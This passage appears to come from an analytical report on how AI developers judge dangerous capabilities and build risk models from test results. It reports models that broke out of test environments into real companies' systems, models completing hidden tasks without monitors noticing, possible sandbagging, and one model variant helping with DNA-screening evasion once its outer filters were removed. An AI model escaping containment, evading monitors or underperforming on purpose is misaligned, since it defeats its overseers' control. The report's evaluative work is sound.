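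A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence from the human evaluations must be. If the two CB-2 tests are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.7, together they multiply the odds of CB-2 by 2.8. Starting from even odds, the human evaluations would need a ratio of about 1 in 53 to bring the chance of CB-2 down to 5 percent. If weaker models nearly always show these weaknesses, a model that could replace a specialist would have to show them in no more than about 1 in 53 cases. With a starting chance of 20 percent, the required ratio is about 1 in 13.

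Anthropic publishes no estimate of this kind, but a positive control could help provide one. The same reviewers could consult a world-leading human specialist through a text chat, without knowing whether a person or a model was answering. Suppose each reviewer gave such a specialist the top rating of 4 only 30 percent of the time. Three independent reviewers would then all give lower ratings 34 percent of the time, so the absence of a 4 would be weak evidence against CB-2.

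### A verdict carried from model to model

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about several models in a row, partly by comparing each with the one before. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5, it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It then decided that Mythos 5.1 had not significantly improved on Mythos 5's disqualifying weaknesses. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on "several" of the weaknesses. That wording leaves open whether it improved on the others. If each weakness is disqualifying by itself, one remaining weakness is enough to support the same conclusion, but Opus 5.5 may still be closer to the threshold than Mythos 5.1 was.

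The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes results from another team exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

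Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The method can also miss a slow rise. If each comparison can miss a gain of 5 points on some scale, the three steps from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 can hide a gain of 15. These verdicts also don't confirm one another, because a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to the later models. Comparing every new model directly with a fixed standard would keep missed gains from adding up and mistakes from carrying over.

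Anthropic had changed the threshold from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for scarce experts, which is strictly harder to meet. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected to the change and criticised the company for presenting it in a system card as a clarification. The wording matters because Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is much closer to the old threshold than to the new one. There may be good reasons to focus on specialists, but outsiders comparing verdicts over time need to know whether the model or the threshold changed.

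### Crossing results that did not decide

Anthropic sometimes sets aside a result that crosses a threshold because it doubts the test. In a simulated covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for a higher level of concern about manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The second reason is stronger, because success against simulated people may not carry over to real ones, whereas saturation doesn't show that a model at the top of the scale lacks the ability.

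Anthropic had similar doubts about a reassuring result, Mythos 5.1's on the DNA screening test. It plans to retire the test because the automatic grader can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work. Discounting flawed tests whether their results are reassuring or worrying guards against keeping only the convenient results.

Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers for cyberattacks, even though the model produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser. The higher tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself and develop novel offensive abilities, which Anthropic had not seen. The Firefox test can't show whether a model can do this, because the model is given known crashes to start from. In a test more relevant to the higher tier, the model has to find and exploit flaws in about 830 parts of open-source software,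 with no clues about where to look. Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, up from 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

Anthropic's judgment on automated AI research rests on evidence that is even less formal. One condition for crossing the company's threshold is that AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Recent models have surpassed the human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company no longer runs those tasks for this decision. The main evidence on Mythos 5.1 was that staff had used it extensively and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. In outside tests, METR also found it below expert level at research judgment.

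For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again decided that the threshold did not apply, and Mowshowitz disagreed. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. If METR and Anthropic measure the same quantity, the best estimate is just under the threshold, but the plausible range extends well past it. An assessor who requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold would say it has not, but one who requires proof that the model is below the threshold could not say that it is.

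### Incidents that changed a risk rating

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. It raised its rating to "low" in its August Risk Report because of a series of disclosures within a few weeks. On July 21, OpenAI reported that the models that broke out of its test environment had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, described the first three of the four cases in which Claude entered real systems. On August 4, AISI reported its own incident with Mythos 5.

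Anthropic raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, not because it had added up a new score. It says it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Raising the rating anyway can be reasonable, because an argument that a model's behaviour is well understood becomes less credible when surprising behaviour is discovered, even if nobody can yet identify the faulty step.

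A few incidents should move the rating more if they come from separate sources. Suppose an assessor sees a 5 percent chance of a serious gap in Anthropic's understanding of its models, and thinks an incident of this kind is four times as likely if the gap exists. One incident would raise the chance of a gap to 17 percent, and four independent incidents would raise it to 93 percent. But Anthropic notes that all four of its own cases came from one evaluation partner, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

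The AISI case is more independent because a different organisation ran the test and, according to Anthropic, switched on internet access deliberately, as it usually did at the time. If the partner's four cases count once and AISI's nine runs count once, the chance of a gap rises to 46 percent. Anthropic does not explain how much each incident contributed to its new rating, so outsiders can't check whether it counted them this way.

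The "low" rating then stayed the same despite mixed evidence about Mythos 5.1. This evidence concerned the first of the eight claims in Anthropic's August argument, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. On LinuxArena, which measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It did no better than the earlier model on SHADE-Arena, a similar test, and was slightly better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

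Anthropic judged that the first claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it had also improved its monitor. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. Against the old monitor, Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15 percent in both settings. The better monitor made up for the model's improvement with extended reasoning but not without it. Anthropic's verdict depends on how it weighs the two settings, and it gives no rule for doing so.

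Anthropic also had less experience using Mythos 5.1 than it had with Mythos 5, which weakened its alignment assessment. It considered the effect small because several "convergent" arguments support the same claims, although those arguments are not fully independent.

### Mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's November 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed results of another kind. The model far exceeded the median human expert on every knowledge test, but compared with GPT-6 Astra some scores rose and others fell:

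| Test | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| VCT | Up about 3 points, to about 61% |
| VCT-v2, an update that is harder to answer by shortcuts | Up about 3 points, to about 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Up modestly |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Down |
| World-Class Biology, on highly specialised knowledge | Down |
| Advanced Screening Evasion, an agent task | Down from 72.8% to 69.8% |

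SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step change in biological capability. The mixed scores support this, since three rose and three fell, and a large general improvement should raise nearly all of them. VCT and VCT-v2 are two versions of one test, so a fairer count is two up and three down. VCT-v2 is still useful as a check on VCT. The model scored about the same on both, so shortcuts in the original questions probably don't explain its high score.

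A finding about how much a model's ability has changed doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's thresholds concern the level of ability, and GPT-6 Astra had already crossed the High threshold on three of the four tests for it. A successor with no step change would probably have about the same ability. SecureBio's finding is more relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts and new threats, because crossing it would probably take a further advance.

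Another agent task, ReproBAIT, shows why the choice of comparison matters. The model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. With all biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9 and 106.6 percent of the published performance, sometimes exceeding the original. That is a strong absolute result, whatever happened to the knowledge scores.

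The most consequential finding was that the early variant refused only 2.1 percent of requests to help evade DNA screening once SecureBio had turned off the outer filters, compared with 100 percent for earlier OpenAI models. In some cases where it did not refuse, the model replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the method, which a user could apply to a harmful sequence. Every variant with full safeguards refused all the requests.

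Meanwhile, the variants' VCT scores stayed between about 59 and 62 percent. Those scores exclude refused questions, so they measure what the model knows when it answers. An assessor who tested only the fully protected version would have seen every screening request refused, and could not have known that the early variant relied on its outer filters to block them. An attacker who got past those filters would have met almost no further resistance.

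### Why benchmarks and laboratory trials disagree

In biology, results differ most between written tests and uplift trials. Models score far above experts on written questions, but the trials have not shown that AI makes untrained people much better at laboratory work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based problems from eight benchmarks. Novices who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

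Laboratory results are much less striking. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that resemble steps in viral genetics. The group with AI did an estimated 1.42 times as well overall, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the difference could be due to chance. The clearest gain was in growing cells. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten novices to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. They also found no significant difference, as expected with so few people.

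Part of the explanation is that the laboratory trials are weak tests. Suppose 10 percent of unaided novices can complete a procedure, and AI doubles that to 20 percent. A trial with 153 people would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 400 people. The interval in Hong and colleagues' trial includes 2, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubles novices' success rate. It also can't rule out that AI makes them slightly worse.

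However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two trials. The computer-based effect was 2.9 times as large as the laboratory effect, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 6.5.

Some of that difference may arise because success rates cannot exceed 100 percent. If half of unaided novices already succeed at a laboratory task, AI can at most double their success rate, whereas a fourfold improvement is possible on a benchmark where unaided novices get 10 percent right. Comparing the two ratios can therefore make the laboratory effect look smaller than it is.

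The trials also measure different abilities. A computer task tests knowledge, analysis and planning, while a laboratory task also requires hands-on skill and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. Building a weapon takes both kinds of work, so a high score on one can't make up for inability on the other. Hong and colleagues' participants used models from the middle of 2025, so the result doesn't show how much models from late 2026 would help.

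There is also evidence of a real limit, but it may lie as much in how people use the model as in the model itself. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with AI did worse than the AI alone. Participants in both laboratory trials struggled with wrong answers and lacked the skill to use good ones. Similarly, in Anthropic's red teaming, users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors forward.

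If so, trained people may gain more than novices. In a 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI had 50 experts and 50 students plan biological threats on paper. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on planning tasks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. That difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

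Neither laboratory trial enrolled experts, so the results are evidence about claims like OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, and have little bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. For the High claim, an assessor could treat the benchmark scores as good evidence that the model has the knowledge, and the laboratory results as inconclusive evidence about whether novices can use it. Averaging the two would hide that nobody has yet measured the latter well.

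### Whether companies explain their verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers usually don't explain why their published test results support the conclusion that a model is not too dangerous, even when the scores look alarming.

Anthropic's 2026 assessments partly explain how the company weighed mixed results. For CB-2, it explains why strong automated scores aren't enough, names the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, and connects them to the specialist's role in developing a weapon. A reader can dispute each step, for instance by arguing that an expert user could supply the missing judgment, so the team would no longer need a specialist.

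The criticism still applies to how much evidence would be enough. Anthropic sets a level of "notable" capability for each automated test, but Mythos 5.1 reached most of those levels without changing the CB-2 verdict. Four weaknesses decided the verdict, and Anthropic doesn't say at what level they would stop being disqualifying. Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2 is much the same complaint more than a year later. The reasons have become clearer, but outsiders still can't predict the verdict from the results.

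Outside checking is also uneven. METR tested Mythos 5.1's research abilities and published its own conclusions. In biology, outside organisations built or graded several of Anthropic's tests, but the company does not report that any of them reviewed the CB-2 verdict, which depends heavily on a few experts' opinions. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's biological results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its interpretation of them, with those in SecureBio's report.

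### Expert judgment or a fixed formula

A fixed formula would make verdicts predictable, but it needs inputs that evaluators often lack. Nobody has a set of models known to be able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist, so the likelihood ratios for CB-2 would be guesses. Tests also saturate and change between releases. When Anthropic updated its version of VCT, the score for Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and the score for Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A formula with weights based on the old version would have given different results for both models, although only the test had changed.

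Experts can also see why a model failed. A wrong dose and a badly formatted answer may lose the same number of points, but only the wrong dose reveals a weakness that would matter to an attacker. Experts can also respond to evidence no one planned for, such as a model entering a real company's systems during a test, which no formula written in June 2026 would have had a term for.

The same freedom can also lead to bad judgments. Three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 ratings as far apart as 0 and "comparable to a knowledgeable specialist", so choosing three different experts could have changed the overall result. Assessors may become used to small increases. A developer that wants to release its model also has a reason to give more weight to the remaining weaknesses than to the new strengths, and without a rule set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

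Evaluators can limit this freedom while keeping the advantages of judgment. Before testing, they can write down which weaknesses would be disqualifying, how they will recognise them, and what result would count as overcoming each one. They can ask the experts to record their ratings before any discussion, so that one persuasive person doesn't influence them all. They can also calculate what the results would imply under a few plausible assumptions about overlap. If the experts' verdict is very different, the evaluators should identify the evidence that explains the difference, such as a faulty grader or a step that the model can't complete.

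## Turn the judgment into a risk estimate others can check

The judgment that a model probably has a dangerous capability is only one input to an estimate of how much harm it would cause. The harm also depends on how many people would try to use the capability, what else they would need, and how well their targets defend themselves. A risk model combines these factors. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on which methods qualify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that a risk model must combine several kinds of evidence, including capability tests, uplift studies, usage data and incident reports.

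### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep the combinations that are plausible and that AI is likely to change.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
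3. Estimate a baseline for every parameter, assuming that attackers get no significant help from AI.
4. Choose an indicator, usually a benchmark, for each parameter that AI could change.
5. Ask experts to map benchmark results to parameter values.
6. Aggregate the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every parameter from the experts' ranges and calculates the expected harm, which gives a distribution instead of one figure.

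Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, criminal groups break into small companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year, a 6.4 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million in damage a year.

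The indicators were Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a group would be to complete each step if a given benchmark task were the hardest its AI could solve. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

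An analyst can use the combined judgment from a suite in such a risk model, in place of a single benchmark score, by giving each level of capability a probability. Suppose expected losses are $100 million a year if an AI model lacks a capability and $1 billion if it has it. If the odds start even and eight independent tests find no sign of the capability, the chance that the model has it falls to 0.01 percent, and the expected loss is $100.1 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tests share a setup that can't detect the capability, the chance that the model has it is 9 percent, and the expected loss is $182 million.

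### Correlation between steps can raise the risk

Dependence also matters within a scenario. Suppose an attack requires three steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If they always succeed or fail together, the probability is 0.5, four times as high.

Differences in attackers' skill can produce a milder version of this. If half of the attackers have a 90 percent chance at every step and the other half have 10 percent, the average at each step is 50 percent. But the skilled attackers complete all three steps 72.9 percent of the time and the others 0.1 percent, so the overall chance is 36.5 percent.

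In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance that an attacker completes each step after completing the previous ones. In the example, the answers should be 50 percent for the first step, 82 percent for the second and 89 percent for the third, which multiply to 36.5 percent. The third figure is higher than the second because an attacker who has completed two steps is more likely to be skilled. An expert who considered only that the attacker had completed the second step would answer 82 percent for the third as well. This makes little difference over three steps, but over ten it would give an overall chance of 8 percent instead of 17 percent.

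The method leaves out other links. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to be weak (10 attackers, each with a 5 percent chance of success) or strong (30 attackers, each with a 15 percent chance). The expected number of successes is 2.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives only 2.

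Correlation has the opposite effect for alternative routes. If an attacker has two independent routes that each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent. That chance falls to 50 percent if the routes always work or fail together.

If nobody knows how the steps are related, the individual probabilities only set limits. For *n* necessary steps,

lowest possible chance = the sum of the probabilities − (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative

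highest possible chance = the probability of the least likely step

If each of three steps has a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that all three succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It would be 0 if, for instance, everyone who could complete the first step failed the second. An analyst who can rule out such opposing patterns can narrow the range to between 0.125 and 0.5. The range is also narrower when each step is likely to succeed. For three steps at 0.9, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9.

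A Bayesian network can represent these links if analysts can estimate them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such networks for setting limits on cyber risk, but notes that they will need many variables. Jackson and colleagues point out that the calculations become harder as a network grows, and that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts.

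### Shared benchmarks and shared experts

In the ransom scenario, experts estimated ten parameters, five from BountyBench and five from Cybench. A fixed set of five tasks represented each benchmark. BountyBench informed the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and three steps of the attack.

Suppose success on BountyBench makes AI look more useful to criminals than it is, so that all five of these parameters come out 20 percent too high. The total is then about 2.5 times what it should be, because 1.2⁵ is about 2.5. If the five errors had separate causes and were as likely to be low as high, some would cancel out, and the total would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5.

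Some of the connections are also weak. Neither benchmark covers ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench for it, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files.

Poor elicitation could affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues assume the test results are accurate, but acknowledge that poor elicitation or sandbagging would make all their risk estimates too low. They expect this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if they modelled it.

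The experts' estimates overlap too. All nine worked from the same baseline and discussed their first estimates before giving their final ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent estimates would be. An individual expert may also be optimistic or pessimistic about every step. The simulation preserves that pattern by taking all the parameters from one expert at a time. If one expert gives every step of a three-step attack a 90 percent chance of success and another gives every step 10 percent, this method gives an average of 36.5 percent for the whole attack. Averaging their answers for each step first would give 12.5 percent.

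The simulated experts agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did. Since all five came from one language model, their agreement may reflect a lack of variety rather than greater accuracy. Both groups assessed the ransom scenario, and the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

### When to report a range

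A single probability can hide whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. Estimating the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, based on those three sides, hides the fact that anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

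Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the Belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it. The upper figure, 4/6, is its Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, and the gap between the two figures is ignorance.

The same distinction applies to eight clear results. Suppose assessors are 90 percent confident that the setup works, and would conclude that the model is harmless if a working setup gave eight clear results. Their Belief in danger is 0 because they have no evidence of it, but its Plausibility is 10 percent because the setup may not work. Reporting both figures shows that all the remaining doubt concerns the setup. A single figure of 9 percent would not show this, because it could also describe a suite in which some tests had crossed their thresholds.

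Lohn thinks ordinary probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. A range is more appropriate when the main unknown is how the tests or steps are related. If the whole range lies on one side of the level that would change the decision, nobody needs to narrow it. If the range includes that level, the decision depends on an assumption about that relationship, and the report should state the assumption.

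Overlapping evidence also affects the estimate in this framework. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts have Beliefs of 4.5 and 6 percent in a catastrophe, and each is 70 percent ignorant. If their evidence is independent, a standard rule gives a combined Belief of 7.8 percent. If both have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different rule, which gives 5.2 percent.

Lohn acknowledges that this approach can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers depending on the combination rule, and that analysts have more practice estimating probabilities. When experts disagree, Belief and Plausibility are also not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

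### Decide the rule first, then vary the assumptions

A report that others can check starts with a decision rule written before testing. Kaur recommends registering the categories of harm, the harm rates that the tests should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria in advance. The rule can take the form of a required likelihood ratio:

required ratio = 1 ÷ (*L* × prior odds that the model is dangerous)

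As before, *L* is how many times worse a wrongful release is than a needless delay. If *L* is 100, an evaluator who starts from even odds needs results with a ratio of 1 in 100 or lower to justify release, while one who starts from odds of 1 to 4 needs only 1 in 25. Fixing *L* and the starting odds early prevents the evaluator from later choosing odds that make the results sufficient.

The report should then include the table of shared features and recalculate the conclusion under several assumptions. For eight clear results and even prior odds, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

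| Correlation between tests when the setup works | No chance of a blind setup | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 6% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 12% | 18% |

These figures account for correlation by using the effective number of tests, then apply the blind-spot formula. If *L* is 4, the results justify release in all twelve cases. If *L* is 100, they justify it in only two, both of which assume that the setup cannot have a blind spot. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's assumptions can look up a different cell.

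### Find the result that decides the verdict

Next, the evaluator removes each result in turn and recalculates. Suppose three of the eight results cross their thresholds and five do not. If the tests are independent, the likelihood ratio is about 9 to 1 in favour of danger. Removing any one of the three crossing results lowers it to about 1 to 1.6, so the evidence then favours safety. The report should name all three tests, because an error in any of them would reverse the verdict.

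The evaluator should also group the results that share a feature and remove each group as a whole. For example, if one AI judge marked two of the three crossing tests and none of the others, removing both leaves a ratio of about 1 in 23. The verdict then depends on that judge, and having people mark the answers again would be an easy way to check it.

### Show where the assessors disagree

An average hides disagreement, so the report should list each assessor's estimate and reasons. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was as low as 0.08 for one expert and as high as 0.8 for another. Some experts evidently took little account of how unusual their views were, although an unusual estimate isn't necessarily wrong.

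Lohn suggests asking assessors separately how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. In a study of extinction caused by AI, a sceptical group put the probability by 2100 at 0.1 percent and a concerned group at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both figures are mathematically consistent with the same Belief in extinction, 0.05 percent, if the sceptics see far more evidence against it. Asking both questions would show whether assessors disagree about the evidence for the risk or the evidence against it.

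Evaluators can also test the reviewers. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

### A form for the result

Kaur provides a reporting template for a test that finds nothing harmful. The table adapts some of the template's fields to the eight-test suite and adds two that a suite needs: the dependence between tests and the chance of a blind setup. The entries are hypothetical.

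| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Novices who use the model to complete a specified virology task |
| Elicitation | One setup for all eight tests |
| Unit, number of trials, crossing results | One test; 8 trials; 0 crossing |
| Crossing rate for dangerous models | 70%, measured on named positive controls |
| Crossing rate for harmless models | 5% |
| Correlation between tests | 0.1 to 0.5 |
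| Chance of a blind setup | 1% to 10% |
| Ratio required for release | 1 in 100 (*L* = 100, even prior odds) |
| Ratio achieved | Between 1 in 70 and 1 in 5 |
| Claim that the results support | The odds of danger are 5 to 70 times lower than before testing, which is not enough for release |

Each test in the suite also needs its own entries for the number of questions, how they are clustered, and an upper confidence limit.

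Kaur's last field is for stating whether the harm is probably too rare for a clean record to show that it is absent. For example, if a harm rate is below about 0.0014 percent, a clean record on at most 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds of that rate compared with half that rate. In such cases, Kaur recommends that the evaluator say so and name the other evidence the decision relies on, instead of running a larger benchmark.

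### Choose the next test

If the evidence isn't sufficient, Murray and colleagues recommend running the experiments that could change the risk estimate most. A ninth test similar to the first eight often wouldn't change the estimate much, however accurate it is.

Suppose all eight tests are clear, they are independent apart from a 10 percent chance of a blind setup, and the prior odds are even. The chance that the model is dangerous is now 9.1 percent. The evaluator can compare the options by calculating what each possible result would do to that figure:

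| Next step | Chance of danger after a reassuring result | Chance of danger after a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth test with the same setup | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Equally accurate test with a new setup, which has its own independent 10% chance of being blind | 3.7% | 56% |
| Same, but the new setup has a 50% chance of being blind if the old one is | 6.2% | 43% |
| Weaker test that catches 40% of dangerous models, with an independent new setup | 6.3% | 42% |
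| Check of the original setup on positive controls | 1.1% | 50% |

A ninth test with the same setup is almost useless whatever its result, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the setup works. This is true even if the test would catch 90 percent of dangerous models in a working setup.

A test with a new setup can raise or lower the figure a lot because its likely errors differ from those of the first eight. For the same reason, the weaker test in the fourth row is more useful than a ninth accurate test with the old setup.

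The last row assumes, as before, that the check exposes nine in ten blind setups and never raises a false alarm. It offers the most reassurance, but an evaluator mainly worried about sandbagging should instead choose a test the model is less likely to recognise.

The choice also depends on the decision rule. If the developer will release the model only when the chance of danger is below 5 percent, a clear result on the new independent setup would be enough to allow release, but a clear result on the weaker test would not.

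The analyst can compare the parameters of a full risk model in the same way. In the nine cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so none was an obvious priority. But their benchmarks barely cover social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). A first good test of that skill would probably add more information than another set of hacking tasks like Cybench's.
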